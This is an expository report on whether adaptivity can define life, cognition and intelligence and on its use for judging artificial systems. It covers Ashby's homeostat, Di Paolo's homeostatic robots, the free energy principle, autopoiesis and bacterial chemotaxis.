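# Adaptivity as a Definition of Life, Cognition and Intelligence, and Its Use for Judging Artificial Systems

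## What adapting can mean, and what a definition is for

Adaptivity is a system's capacity to change in response to circumstances so as to keep or improve some outcome. Many accounts in biology, cognitive science and artificial intelligence (AI) treat it as what makes a system alive, cognitive or intelligent. They disagree about what adapting is, and simple examples show why. A thermostat switches on the heating when the room gets cold. A bacterium swims towards sugar. A chatbot explaining a tax form to a ten-year-old drops the jargon. All three adjust to circumstances, yet few people would call all three alive or all three intelligent.

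The disagreement matters when people decide which artificial systems to watch or restrict. A test for adapting might help them if adapting distinguishes agents, meaning systems that act towards goals, from other systems. But if the word covers several unrelated capacities, people using the test could allow a dangerous system and block a harmless one.

### Four senses of the word

Regulation means acting to stay within viability limits, the range of conditions in which a system continues to exist as the system it is. A person's body keeps its temperature near 37 degrees by shivering in the cold and sweating in the heat, and the person dies if that temperature strays far enough. A thermostat is a poor example of regulation in this strict sense, because the householder chooses the temperature range it maintains and the thermostat itself would be undamaged in a freezing room.

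Learning is a lasting change in one system, caused by its experience. A child burns a hand on a stove and a year later still keeps away from stoves.

Evolution is change over generations through inheritance, variation and selection. When an antibiotic kills most of the bacteria in a population, the resistant ones survive and divide, and soon the drug hardly works, without any single bacterium having to change.

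Flexible response is handling a new situation well without any lasting change in the system. A driver who finds a way round a closed road responds flexibly, even if she has forgotten the route by evening. The chatbot's plain-language tax advice is also a flexible response, because the chatbot's weights (the numbers in its neural network that training adjusts) normally stay fixed while people use it.

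Definitions of life have long shifted between these senses of adapting. *On the Liveliness of Artificial Life* (2023) collects 135 definitions. One of the older ones, which the list dates to 1884, is by the philosopher Herbert Spencer and defines life entirely as adapting, the "continuous adjustment" of internal relations to external ones. That description fits a sweating runner, a dog that learns its name, and a species whose fur thickens over ten thousand years.

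### Life, cognition and intelligence

Life, cognition and intelligence, which adaptivity is supposed to define, also differ from one another. Cognition covers the processes by which a system takes in its surroundings and guides its behaviour, and theorists dispute whether all living things have it. Intelligence is how well a system solves problems or reaches goals, and it usually comes in degrees. A system can have life or intelligence without much of the other, as with a chess program that plays superbly but isn't alive, or moss, which is alive but does little that people would call solving problems.

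How much life, cognition and intelligence differ depends on which sense of adapting a theorist picks. Gomila and Müller (2012), in *Challenges for Artificial Cognitive Systems*, define a cognitive system as one that learns from individual experience and uses the knowledge flexibly to achieve its own goals. By this definition, creatures that run on reflexes alone are alive but not cognitive, and a body shape that evolution has fitted to its surroundings does not count as knowledge. Machines can still qualify, which Gomila and Müller intended because they thought that ruling out artificial cognition at the start would beg the question. They admit that their definition leaves borderline cases and argue that any other would too.

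Life itself has attracted the most definitions. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, sorts them into five families:

- Thermodynamic definitions: a living thing maintains its order by consuming free energy (energy able to do work) from its environment, an idea that goes back to the physicist Erwin Schrödinger in 1944.
- Definitions by metabolism, membrane and template: life is a coupled chemical system that has all three, as the chemist Tibor Gánti proposed in 1971.
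- Definitions by self-production, or autopoiesis: life is a network of processes that makes its own components and its own boundary.
- Darwinian definitions: life is "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution", the wording that NASA uses.
- Cluster definitions: life is a family of properties, and a thing can have more or fewer of them.

Evolution, the third sense of adapting, is central to the Darwinian family of definitions. Regulation is closely related to the thermodynamic and self-producing families, though maintaining order may not be the same as acting to stay within limits.

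Every family of definitions has difficult borderline cases. Fire processes energy and rock formations have organisation, yet neither is alive, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Life* points out. NASA's definition might include viruses while excluding mules, which are sterile. Because evolution happens to populations rather than individuals, a Darwinian definition and a definition by regulation can both be right about a mule's family tree and still disagree about the mule. *The problem of defining life* (Abbott and Persson, 2026) reports an informal poll of 40 biologists at Lund University, who split almost exactly in half on whether viruses are alive, although most introductory textbooks say they are not. Abbott and Persson then tried the cluster approach with a statistical model. Living and non-living things fell into groups by overall similarity, but it proved hard to find one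 set of criteria that both defined known life and helped to recognise unfamiliar life.

This makes sweeping verdicts about machines hard to defend. In *A New Form Of Life*, the biologist William Haseltine (2026) claims that AI is alive by any working definition that draws on biology, but Gánti's biological definition requires a membrane, which AI lacks.

### What 68 experts wrote

*What Lives?* (Bender, Kofman and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers whose papers bear on what life is to define it in at most three sentences, or to argue that nobody can. The preprint analyses 68 answers from 14 countries, 41 of them from people at US institutions. Two answers came from the study's own authors. *Biological Theory* has since published the work.

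Bender and colleagues first sorted the definitions by hand. Dynamics, including self-organisation, appeared in 29% of them, thermodynamics in 26%, and information or pattern in 25%. Adapting is not a separate category in their table, though the idea appears in definitions throughout it. Of the respondents, 54% treated life as a matter of degree.

Then came a mechanical comparison. Three language models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) scored every pair of definitions from −1, for incompatible frameworks, to 1, for full alignment. Each model scored each pair three times in each order, so that the final figure *r* for a pair averages 18 scores. The researchers turned it into a distance,

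*d* = √(2(1 − *r*)),

which is 0 for complete agreement and 2 for complete opposition. A clustering algorithm joined the nearest definitions, then the nearest groups, and the researchers cut the process off where another merger would have thrown clearly different ideas together. Eight clusters remained. Two of them, "Cognitive Autonomy" with 24 members and "Dissipative Self-Organizing Systems" with 21, hold 66% of all the definitions. (Dissipative systems keep up their order by using up a flow of energy.) At the far edge sits a cluster of two, for whom the line between living and non-living exists mainly in the eye of the observer.

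Claude then wrote a consensus definition for each cluster and was told to use only ideas that more than half of the cluster's members shared. In the largest cluster's definition, life is a self-maintaining, goal-directed system that processes information to adapt to changes in its environment. Adapting here seems to mean regulation. In the neighboring cluster's definition, feedback mechanisms "enable adaptation and evolution over time", which is at least partly about change across generations.

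The individual answers show more clearly than the summaries that people use much the same vocabulary for all four senses of adapting. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen describes a network that acts to compensate for changes which would otherwise threaten its self-maintenance, which is almost word for word the definition of regulation. The psychologist Arthur Reber requires "adaptive decisions" when information is ambiguous, which is closer to flexible response. The biologist Arthur Lander says life begins when natural selection gives rise to automatic control, so he requires both past evolution and present regulation. Michael Levin, who co-authored the study, writes that living beings remember and anticipate, which suggests learning.

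Bender and colleagues take the crowding in the middle as a sign of emerging consensus, but the evidence for that is fairly weak. They chose the respondents themselves and say that the group represents no field. The models, working separately, found anywhere from 7 to 11 clusters, and all three agreed on whether to group or separate only 53.7% of the pairs. Some of the machine-written analysis is also careless. In the supplement that Bender and colleagues published with the journal version, Llama's account of a cluster with three members refers to "both definitions". A language model that compares sentences may well also group two experts who write "adapt" but mean different things by it. The survey is good evidence that ideas about self-maintenance and response to the environment are common among the people it reached, but poor evidence that those people would agree about a given machine.

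### How to judge a definition

When two definitions classify a virus differently, more facts about viruses may not resolve the difference. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced the same difficulty with probability, and his method for handling it in *Logical Foundations of Probability* has become a standard tool. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) applies that method to six definitions of intelligence, including adaptation to the environment.

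Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing a vague everyday concept with a sharper one for scientific use. In his view, we can ask whether the replacement is satisfactory and whether it does better than a rival, but it makes no good sense to ask whether it is true. He gave four tests for judging a replacement.

Similarity to ordinary use comes first. The new concept should work in most cases where people used the old one, though it may differ from it a good deal. Chen's example of a failure is defining intelligence as the time someone needs to run 100 metres, which is precise and easy to measure but has nothing to do with intelligence. Carnap's example of a permissible departure is "fish", which once included whales, seals and most other sea animals. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that lost some similarity to the old one but was more useful to biology.

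Exactness requires clear rules of use that connect the concept with the rest of science, as physicists connected temperature with the motion of molecules. Chen objects that a dictionary that explains intelligence as the ability to "understand and learn well" has only moved the vagueness into other words. A concept is fruitful when it supports general statements, which for an empirical concept means laws. Simplicity matters least, and it helps to choose between candidates that do about equally well on everything else.

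The definition "adjusts to circumstances" is simple and close to ordinary speech. But it is inexact, as the thermostat, the bacterium and the chatbot show, and probably not fruitful either, since it is hard to think of an interesting law that holds for all three. Each of the four narrower senses is more exact but loses part of the word's everyday meaning.

Carnap also thought the quarrel over probability had lasted so long because people used one word for two concepts: the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis, and the relative frequency of an event in the long run. Critics kept attacking each other's definitions, although these were definitions of different concepts. Carnap held that no broader concept covers both. "Adapting" looks like a similar case. Whether a broader concept joins its four senses is an open question, but anyone who claims that one does has to say what it is.

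### Whether anyone should define life

Some philosophers think the whole effort is a mistake, and they have two quite different reasons.

Carol Cleland and Christopher Chyba argued in 2002 that a definition of life presupposes a theory of life, which nobody has. They compare the situation with attempts to define water before modern chemistry. Alchemists classed *aqua regia* and *aqua fortis* as waters, which was reasonable given the features they could observe. It took the theory of atoms and molecules, rather than a better-worded definition, to show that water is H₂O, *aqua fortis* is nitric acid and *aqua regia* is a mixture of nitric and hydrochloric acids. Biology is arguably in a worse position than alchemy was, because all known life shares a single origin, which makes it hard to tell which features are essential to life and which are inherited accidents. Cleland therefore prefers tentative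 criteria to definitions, because she fears that a definition would blind researchers to unfamiliar kinds of life.

The comparison assumes that life, like water, is a natural kind with a hidden nature that some future theory will uncover. If life is more like "weed" or "furniture", there is no such theory to wait for. Daniel McShea, a biologist in the survey, thinks there is a good case that life is not a natural kind. Waiting also has a drawback, because engineers are already building the borderline cases.

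Machery (2012), in *Why I stopped worrying about the definition of life*, argues that defining life is impossible if the aim is to capture the everyday concept, and pointless if the aim is a scientific one. The everyday concept has no definition, on this view, because psychologists have found that people tend to sort things by resemblance to typical examples rather than by a list of conditions. Defining a scientific concept may be possible, but astrobiologists, molecular biologists and builders of artificial life need different things from the word, and no neutral standpoint makes one of their concepts the right one. Machery concludes that scientists, philosophers and ethicists should stop trying to define life.

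*Life's mechanism* (2020) addresses the everyday half of the dilemma. Machery's argument extends to words as plain as "dog", whose definitions all have exceptions and ambiguities, but the paper defines "dog" anyway. Its definition is long-winded and relies on outside information, but an observer can use it to tell a dog from a grey wolf with high confidence. So a definition with exceptions can still be useful. This reply is fair, but it helps less with life, because nobody doubts the ordinary cases and people want a definition for the unusual ones.

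The better reply comes from *Is defining life pointless?* (Bich and Green, 2016), which grants that there is no consensus on necessary and sufficient conditions for life, and proposes looking at how definitions are used in research. NASA can use one definition to help engineers build an instrument for Mars, and doctors can use another to help them decide when a patient has died. On this view, the value of such definitions lies in "their impact on research" (quoted in Quanta Magazine) and does not depend on agreement. Quanta reports that other philosophers consider this an intellectual cop-out.

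The objection is fair if "useful" is left unspecified, since almost any definition is useful for something. It is much weaker once someone names the purpose, because the definition can then fail: an instrument built around it may miss microbes that a later mission finds, or doctors relying on it may stop treatment too early. Machery's dilemma is a strong argument against a single definition of life for everyone, but not against a definition with a stated purpose and a way to check whether it serves that purpose.

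### Five questions for any definition by adapting

For the job of judging artificial systems, anyone who offers adaptivity as the criterion has to answer five questions.

1. Which sense of adapting does the definition use? An argument that starts from regulation and ends with a conclusion about learning has changed the subject on the way.
2. Whose limits or goals are at stake? The thermostat works to a range that its owner chose, whereas the shivering person has a range of her own and dies outside it.
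3. What is the unit? It might be a cell, an organism, a population, a set of weights, or a model together with the software that gives it tools and memory, and a verdict about one of these need not carry over to another.
4. What does the definition admit, and what does it exclude? A definition that lets in candle flames, or shuts out mules, may still be worth having, but its defenders should know the price.
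5. Does the verdict track danger? Nothing guarantees that it will. A virus can kill its host whether or not biologists ever agree that it is alive.

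## Ashby's homeostat, a machine that keeps itself within limits

In 1948 the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine designed only to keep four small magnets near the middle of their range. Time's *The Thinking Machine* compared it to four storage batteries set in a square and reported Ashby's view that nobody had yet designed anything closer to a synthetic human brain. The homeostat did no sums and stored no facts, but Ashby ranked it above calculating machines because they only followed instructions, while it could recover its stability after someone had wired it wrongly.

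*Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) sets out the theory behind the homeostat. Ashby's standard example is a kitten that meets a fire for the first time. It may sniff at the fire, stalk it or walk straight into it. A grown cat sits where its skin is neither too hot nor too cold, and moves back when the fire flares up. Ashby wanted to know what kind of mechanism could turn the kitten's behaviour into the cat's. In *A framework for adaptive behaviour* (2006), the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo stresses that Ashby treated the organism as a purposeless machine, so he had to explain purposeful behaviour rather than assume it.

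### Essential variables

Ashby called a variable essential when it is closely tied to survival and to other essential variables, so that a large change in one sooner or later leads to large changes in the rest. A man soon dies if his systolic blood pressure falls from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, whereas cutting his hair from four inches to one has little effect. When a rat's pulse stops, its breathing soon stops too, its body cools to room temperature and bacteria multiply in its tissues.

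An experimenter can find a species' essential variables by pushing each variable far from its usual value and seeing whether the animal returns to normal or the deviations grow until it has become something very different. This ranks the variables roughly by importance, without a sharp line between essential and inessential ones. Ashby thought a rough ranking was enough.

Ashby then defined behaviour as adaptive if it "maintains the essential variables within physiological limits". The body's internal mechanisms are the clearest cases. When blood sugar falls below about 0.07 per cent, the adrenal glands release adrenaline and the liver turns its stores into glucose. Ashby's definition also covers actions in the outside world. He put a thirsty fish, which only has to swallow, on the same continuous scale as a thirsty antelope, which has to find a river and a safe way down to it. He also went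 through a motor car part by part to argue that its roof, springs and brakes keep the driver's essential variables within narrower limits.

Ashby knew that "adaptation" had more than one meaning. He distinguished the slow development of shivering in a species (evolution, in this report's terms) from the start of shivering in one cold animal (regulation). The kitten's improvement is learning. His definition covers regulation, and he built the homeostat to show how a machine could learn to regulate.

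### How the homeostat works

Each of the four units has a magnet on top that swings on a pivot like a compass needle. The magnet carries a wire that dips into a trough of water with an electrode at each end, and the wire picks up a voltage that depends on where the magnet is pointing. A valve turns the voltage into a current roughly proportional to the magnet's distance from the centre. The current runs through coils in the other three units and moves their magnets, which affect the first magnet in the same way.

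Two settings on each connection determine the direction of the current and the fraction of it that gets through. With some combinations of settings, the magnets settle at the centre and return there when someone pushes one aside. With others, they drive one another further and further out, which Ashby called a runaway.

The new feature of the machine was a stepping switch on each unit. Each of the switch's 25 positions gives the unit's incoming connections a different set of values, which Ashby took from a published table of random numbers. When a magnet swings about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closes and that unit's switch moves to its next position. The switch keeps moving, at intervals of two or three seconds, until the magnet comes back. The four switches allow 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. Chance played a part only in Ashby's choice of values. Once the machine is running, the positions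 of its magnets and switches fully determine what it does next.

Ashby's simplest recording shows a single unit that feeds its current back to its own magnet. He pushed the magnet aside and it went straight back. Then he reversed the connection, so the current drove the magnet away from the centre. When the magnet passed the 45-degree mark, the switch moved one position and set new values. These happened to suit the reversed connection, and the magnet returned. He reversed the connection again. This time three positions left the magnet unstable before a fourth brought it back, and a last push showed that it would stay there.

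He repeated the test with two units, reversing by hand the effect of the first on the second. The switch moved until it reached a position that reversed the effect of the second on the first, which compensated for his change.

Ashby called such a system ultrastable. It contains ordinary variables, here the positions of the magnets, and others that jump to a new value only when an ordinary variable reaches a critical point. The system therefore keeps changing its arrangement until it reaches one that avoids the critical points. An automatic pilot has only ordinary stability. If a mechanic connects it to the ailerons the wrong way round, it makes every roll worse until the plane crashes. A homeostat in its place, though Ashby admitted it was not well suited to the job, would make the roll worse only until its switches began to move.

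So the homeostat adapts in two senses. The magnet's return to the centre is regulation, if the 45-degree mark counts as a limit. The switch's move to a new position is a crude kind of learning, because it is a lasting change caused by the machine's history.

### All at once or part by part

The homeostat is very crude. When it adapts to a second environment, it usually loses its adaptation to the first and has to start from nothing if the first returns. A child, by contrast, still remembers two times two after learning two times three.

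One remedy, waiting for an arrangement that suits every environment, quickly becomes impossible as the number of environments grows. Ashby supposed that one arrangement in ten suits any given environment and that the machine takes a second, on average, to find such an arrangement. Finding one that suits three environments then takes about a minute and a half, and finding one that suits twenty takes 3.2 billion centuries.

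The same thing happens when the machine gets bigger. Suppose that it has *N* variables, and that each has a chance *p* of becoming stable in any second. Ashby compared three ways of getting them all stable:

- All at once, where every variable has to succeed in the same second: about (1/*p*)^*N* seconds.
- In succession, where each variable starts once the one before it is stable: about *N*/*p* seconds.
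- Independently, where all the variables search at the same time and each keeps its success: of the order of 1/*p* seconds.

With a thousand variables and a chance of one half, the first way takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, or about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries. The second takes 2,000 seconds, a little over half an hour. The book prints "about 8 minutes", which does not follow from its own formula. The third takes a few seconds, or around eleven if one waits for the slowest variable. The argument does not depend on the exact numbers. Crystals form from a solution for the same reason. The molecules join one by one, and a visible crystal would never appear if billions of them had to fall into place together.

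Some animals seem to learn separately in different parts of the body. Ashby cites an experiment in which the experimenter fed a sea anemone on one side of its mouth, alternating meat with filter paper soaked in meat juice. After eight or ten trials, the anemone began to reject the paper. When the experimenter switched to the other side, it accepted the paper and had to learn to reject it again.

A system of wholly separate parts adapts quickly, but it cannot do anything that needs the parts to work together. A learner driver who swerves towards the pavement when changing gear has to make steering independent of gear changing, but must still coordinate the clutch and gear lever. Ashby proposed a system with partial and temporary connections, and much of the rest of his book is about how one might work. The homeostat, with its four units all connected, demonstrates the principle only on a scale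 where blind search is still fast enough.

### Thermostats and borrowed limits

Thermostats are an obvious problem for a definition of this kind. Ashby used them as a standard example of stability, along with the governor that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. He equated adaptive behaviour with the behaviour of a stable system whose essential variables stay within normal limits. If the temperature of a bath can count as an essential variable, then the thermostat that controls it is adaptive by this definition.

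Some theorists accept this. In *On the Notion of Cognition*, Gershenson argues that any system that acts successfully knows something, relative to an observer and a context, and is therefore cognitive. On this view, a thermostat is cognitive because it "knows when it is too hot or too cold", and a rock is cognitive because it knows how to fall. Gershenson concedes that this leaves no general border between cognitive and non-cognitive systems, only differences of complexity. The position is consistent, but it can't be used to sort machines because everything passes the test.

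Requiring ultrastability excludes the thermostat, which has no second set of variables that could correct a fault. If someone assembles a thermostat with one component reversed, a small rise in temperature turns the heating up, and the temperature can keep climbing until, for example, the solder melts. The requirement is therefore an improvement on "stays within limits". It still admits the homeostat, but few people would object to calling that machine adaptive.

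People set the homeostat's limits, just as they set a thermostat's. Ashby put the critical point at 45 degrees, but a magnet that swings past it does the machine no harm. A blood pressure of 30 kills a man whatever limit an engineer chooses, because a living thing has to keep making the body on which its limits depend.

Ashby recognized half of this problem. He warned that an ultrastable system may fail if its critical points do not match the limits of its essential variables, and he described a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain and so had no signal when she passed her body's real limits. Her mother several times smelt burning flesh and found her leaning unconcernedly against a hot stove. The homeostat has the opposite problem, because its signal does not correspond to any real limit.

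The definition also has little to do with danger. Another of Ashby's examples is an automatic anti-aircraft gun that uses the error of each shot to improve the next, and behaves indistinguishably from a gun with a human crew. The gun keeps the distance between the shell-burst and the plane small. Its own survival is not involved, so on a strict reading of Ashby's definition it does not adapt, even though it is dangerous to the plane's pilot.

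### Robots with inverted vision

In 2000, Di Paolo tried to move the limits inside the machine. *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* reports the experiment, which used simulated robots that steer towards lights. A small neural network controls each robot. Each artificial neuron has a normal range of activity, and the connections around it change only when its activity is outside that range. This is like giving each neuron its own version of Ashby's stepping switch, except that the connections change gradually by rules instead of jumping to random values.

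Di Paolo produced the robots by artificial evolution, in which a computer repeatedly copies the best performers with small variations. He selected both for reaching a long series of lights and for keeping the neurons within their ranges. Then he swapped the robots' left and right vision. At first they could no longer steer towards the lights, but after a time they recovered this ability, although he had never selected them for coping with inverted vision. Santos and colleagues (2010) point out in *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes* that the model is a minimal version of a study published in 1962, in which a person adapted to a similar disturbance.

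The recovery is impressive because the rule that changes the connections contains no information about lights. When a neuron's activity goes out of range, its connections change, and the robot ends up doing its old task in a new way. But a robot might keep its neurons in range equally well by circling in the dark. These robots recovered because evolution had linked stable neural activity to successful steering, a link that Hiroyuki Iizuka and Di Paolo tried to strengthen in *Extended Homeostatic Adaptation* (2008). The limits also still come from the experimenter, and a robot whose neurons exceed them goes on existing as before.

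Di Paolo later took up that gap in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism* (2010). He returned to the inverted-vision models and asked whether a habit could have an identity of its own, beyond that of the organism. If a way of moving maintains the conditions that sustain it, a disturbance could destroy that pattern even in a robot with an indestructible body. Experiments cannot easily settle whether such a pattern has anything at stake or only persists.

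### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has developed a mathematical version of the idea of staying within limits. In *The free-energy principle: a unified brain theory?* (2010), he starts, much as Ashby did, from the fact that a living thing occupies only a small part of the range of states it could be in. A fish, for instance, is usually in water. Friston replaces the limits with probabilities, so the states that threaten a creature's existence are those in which creatures of its kind are very rarely found.

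The improbability of a sensory state *s* has a standard measure, −ln *p*(*s*), which statisticians call surprise. If a state has a probability of one half, its surprise is about 0.7. If it has a probability of one in a thousand, its surprise is about 6.9. A creature that keeps its average surprise low therefore stays in its usual states. It has no direct way to calculate surprise, however, since that would mean adding up every possible cause of what it senses. Free energy, *F*, is a quantity that it could in principle work with instead:

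*F* = −ln *p*(*s*) + *D*[*q*(*x*) ‖ *p*(*x* | *s*)]

Here *x* stands for the hidden state of the world, *q*(*x*) for the creature's current estimate of it, and *p*(*x* | *s*) for the best estimate possible from its sensory input *s*. *D* measures how far apart the two estimates are and is never below zero, so *F* is never smaller than the surprise. The creature can reduce *F* in two ways. It can improve its estimate, which shrinks *D* and corresponds to perception, or it can act to make its sensory input more probable, as a cold person does by moving nearer to a fire. Friston calls the combination active inference.

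A system can qualify by doing too little. In *Life as we know it* (2013), Friston argued that any system will appear to minimise free energy if it keeps to its characteristic states and has a Markov blanket, a boundary through which all influence between inside and outside has to pass. Two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam seem to meet this description. Each disturbs the other slightly through the beam, they fall into step, and the motion of one then carries information about the motion of the other. One can describe each clock as inferring the other's motion, although nobody thinks either is alive or cognitive.

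In *The Markov blankets of life* (2018), Michael Kirchhoff and colleagues, including Friston, accept the example but reply that the pendulums show mere active inference, while living things show adaptive active inference. A pendulum responds only to the present push of the beam, but an adaptive system has a model that extends over time, so it can compare the likely results of several actions, choose among them and change how it engages with its surroundings.

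This extra requirement excludes both the pendulum and the homeostat, which cannot anticipate anything. Ashby himself remarked that if some harmless-looking position of the magnets released a powerful spring, the machine would move into it anyway. But the definition, which began with regulation, now depends mainly on something closer to flexible response. Looking ahead and staying alive are separate abilities, since a route planner compares the results of different actions but has no limits of its own to stay within.

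Kirchhoff's distinction depends on which systems really have models that reach into the future, so it also needs a way to tell them from systems that an observer can merely describe as having such models. In *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (2020), Manuel Baltieri and colleagues derived an active inference description of the steam-engine governor, one of Ashby's two standard examples of stability. In their equations the governor has a model of its engine, but they take this model to be a description for an observer and not a part of the governor.

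The mathematics may also fit living things less well than its generality suggests. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2022), Miguel Aguilera and colleagues tested the principle's assumptions on simple linear systems. The assumptions held only for a narrow range of parameters, and they required a symmetry between perception and action that would be highly unusual in an organism. If the same is true of more complex systems, the derivation would not apply to many of the organisms Friston meant it to describe, though the looser verbal description would still cover the clocks.

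## A bacterium swimming towards sugar

Ashby chose the limits that his homeostat kept to, but a bacterium has limits of its own, because a cell that gets too little food stops replacing its parts and dies. The human gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* has no nerves, yet it swims towards sugar and away from some poisons. This behaviour, called chemotaxis, has become the standard example in a dispute about whether all living things have cognition. Di Paolo worked out his definition of adaptivity during that dispute.

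### Runs and tumbles

*E. coli* swims by rotating long filaments called flagella. When they turn anticlockwise, the cell moves in a fairly straight line, called a run. When they turn clockwise, the cell tumbles on the spot and then sets off in a more or less random direction. Because it cannot aim at the sugar, it relies on tumbling less often while the concentration is rising, which makes its runs towards the sugar longer than its runs away from it. In *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010) remark that a single cell's path is hard to recognise as a search for food, whereas a whole population clearly moves towards it.

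The cell senses sugar with receptors, proteins that span its membrane. It has only about five types of receptor for some fifty attractants and repellents. When an attractant binds to a receptor, an enzyme inside the cell becomes less active and sends less of a chemical signal to the flagella, which keep turning anticlockwise. If nothing else happened, the cell would stop tumbling wherever sugar was plentiful, even while it was swimming away from the richest spot. A slower reaction prevents this. Other enzymes attach small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors. This makes the first enzyme more active again, and the cell returns to its usual rate of tumbling although the sugar is still there. When the concentration falls, another enzyme removes tags.

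So the binding depends on the present concentration, the number of tags depends on the recent one, and the signal to the flagella reflects the difference. This is why the cell can climb a gradient in both very weak and very strong solutions. But it has no map of the gradient. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde point out in *Defining Agency* (2009) that the cell senses only a single intensity that rises and falls as its flagella turn, and has no access to its own position or movement in space.

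Microbiologists also call the resetting of the receptors "adaptation". Egbert and colleagues distinguish this sensory adaptation from the adaptation of the whole organism, which they define much as Ashby did. Swimming to food is regulation if it helps to keep the cell within its viability limits, whatever the mechanism. The trace the tags leave is too brief to count as learning.

### A cell that makes itself

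In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed that a living thing is a system that produces itself, and they called this autopoiesis. Khachouf, Poletti and Pagnoni (2013), in *The embodied transcendental*, give a later version of the definition, from Varela, which has three parts:

- A network of chemical reactions regenerates at least some of the system's components.
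- The system has a semipermeable boundary, which lets some substances through and keeps others out.
- The reactions that produce this boundary have to take place inside it.

Unlike a car factory, a cell produces itself. Its metabolism takes in nutrients, expels waste and keeps rebuilding the membrane, which stops the metabolism from dispersing. The definition applies to individuals and does not require reproduction, so a sterile mule meets it. A virus outside its host does not, because it produces neither its own components nor its coat.

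Maturana and Varela went further and equated living with cognition. A self-producing cell takes up some chemicals and not others, and its own make-up determines how they affect it. Maturana and Varela considered this selective interaction with the surroundings the simplest form of cognition. The philosopher Evan Thompson, who developed the idea with Varela, explains it with the swimming bacterium. Sucrose is a real part of the bacterium's surroundings, but it is food only in relation to a metabolism that can use it. Some things in its surroundings therefore matter to the bacterium, and enactivists, the theorists in this tradition, call its way of relating to them sense-making.

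In 2004, Paul Bourgine and John Stewart tested the idea that life and cognition are the same by devising a mathematical model of a membrane. As Khachouf and colleagues describe it, a chemical A seeps in from outside. Two molecules of A combine to form B, and the membrane's components, called C, speed up the reaction. These components decay and drift away, leaving holes. When a molecule of B touches the edge of a hole, it turns into C and helps close the hole. The membrane lasts if repair keeps pace with decay, but collapses if the holes become too many or too large.

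The model meets all three parts of Varela's definition. But the arrival of A, which one could regard as its sensory input, never leads to any behaviour. Bourgine and Stewart think that cognition requires a loop in which sensing affects action and action affects what the system senses next, so they conclude that a system can produce itself without being cognitive.

Michel Bitbol and Pier Luigi Luisi reached a similar conclusion by considering a liposome, a tiny bubble with a wall of fatty molecules. The surrounding water contains a precursor that binds to the wall, splits and becomes part of it. The bubble grows until it divides into smaller ones. Bitbol and Luisi agree with Maturana and Varela that cognition lies in an organism's selective exchange with its environment, but they say the selection must come from a metabolism, which the liposome lacks.

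Thompson replies that the disagreement may be only about words. If autopoiesis requires a complex metabolism, the simulated membrane and the liposome are only steps on the way to it, and the original equation still holds. This reply is consistent, but it concedes the main point, because the equation now depends on metabolism and selection rather than self-production. Khachouf and colleagues instead hold that the simulated membrane is not cognitive because it lacks selective receptors or gates for the nutrients it needs.

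### Better and worse ways of staying alive

In 2005 Di Paolo found a gap in the theory that applies to real cells as much as to simulated ones. At any moment, a system either is producing itself or is not. A climber who has fallen off a cliff is alive until she hits the ground, and her cells keep making their components on the way down. If self-production is the only standard, she is no worse off in mid-air than she was on the path. Similarly, a bacterium swimming away from the last of the sugar is, for the moment, as alive as one swimming towards it. Self-production explains why death is bad for an organism, but not why one state short of death is better or worse than another. Di Paolo argued that an organism cannot make sense of its world without such differences.

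He supplied the differences with adaptivity, which in his strict sense means regulation relative to the organism's own viability limits. His full definition has four components:

1. In some circumstances, the system can regulate its states and its relation to its environment.
2. It does so when its states are close enough to the boundary of viability.
3. It distinguishes tendencies that lead towards the boundary from tendencies that lead away from it, and acts according to which it is.
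4. As a result, movement towards the boundary slows or turns into movement away, so the system does not arrive at the boundary still heading outwards.

Let *d* be the distance between the cell's current state and the nearest state in which it would die. Self-production distinguishes only between a living cell (*d* > 0) and a dead one (*d* = 0). An adaptive cell also responds to whether *d* is growing or shrinking. When *d* is small and shrinking, the cell does something that slows or reverses the decrease.

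The words "in some circumstances" allow for failure, since no organism can cope with everything. Toughness does not count as adaptivity, because a cell with a thick wall may survive a shock that kills its neighbours and yet not distinguish or regulate anything. The system also has to respond to a trend before the trend reaches the limit, whereas the homeostat's switches moved only once a magnet had passed its mark. Di Paolo therefore described an action as an event with phases, in which the organism senses a harmful tendency, activates a mechanism against it, reverses the tendency and then switches the mechanism off.

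*Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Egbert, 2013) simulates a cell using two quantities: *F*, the food available to it, and *A*, the chemicals of its metabolism. The cell makes *A* from *F*, existing *A* speeds up the process, and *A* steadily breaks down. If *A* falls to zero, the cell is dead, because production cannot restart without some *A*. For some fixed amounts of food, the amount of *A* the cell starts with determines whether its metabolism settles at a healthy level or dwindles to nothing.

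The living states therefore fall into two regions. In the region that Egbert calls viable, the cell will survive even if the food supply never changes. In the precarious region, it will die unless the supply changes in time. A cell in this region is like the climber in mid-air, except that it may be able to save itself by swimming to where there is more food.

Egbert's model also shows how difficult it is to give a simulated creature limits of its own. Death by starvation follows from the model's chemistry, but Egbert added a second limit by hand, an upper value of *A* at which the cell bursts. Without it, the best strategy was to grow as fast as possible. He concedes that death by overfeeding may be rare or absent in modern bacteria.

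### Following the receptors or following the metabolism

Whether *E. coli* meets Di Paolo's definition depends on what its swimming responds to. In 1969 Julius Adler published experiments which suggested that a chemical's food value does not affect whether the bacteria swim towards it. They were attracted to some chemicals that they could not metabolise, but not to others that they metabolised extensively. Some mutants could metabolise a chemical but no longer swam towards it. For decades, most researchers assumed that the receptors and flagella worked independently of the metabolism.

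This is a problem for anyone who uses the bacterium as the model case of adaptivity. A cell that swims towards a useless chemical is not responding to how close it is to starvation. Its receptors usually lead it to food because evolution has favoured cells whose receptors do so, much as artificial evolution linked neural stability to steering in Di Paolo's robots. The cell therefore steers by a standard that comes from natural selection among its ancestors, even though the limits of what it can survive are its own.

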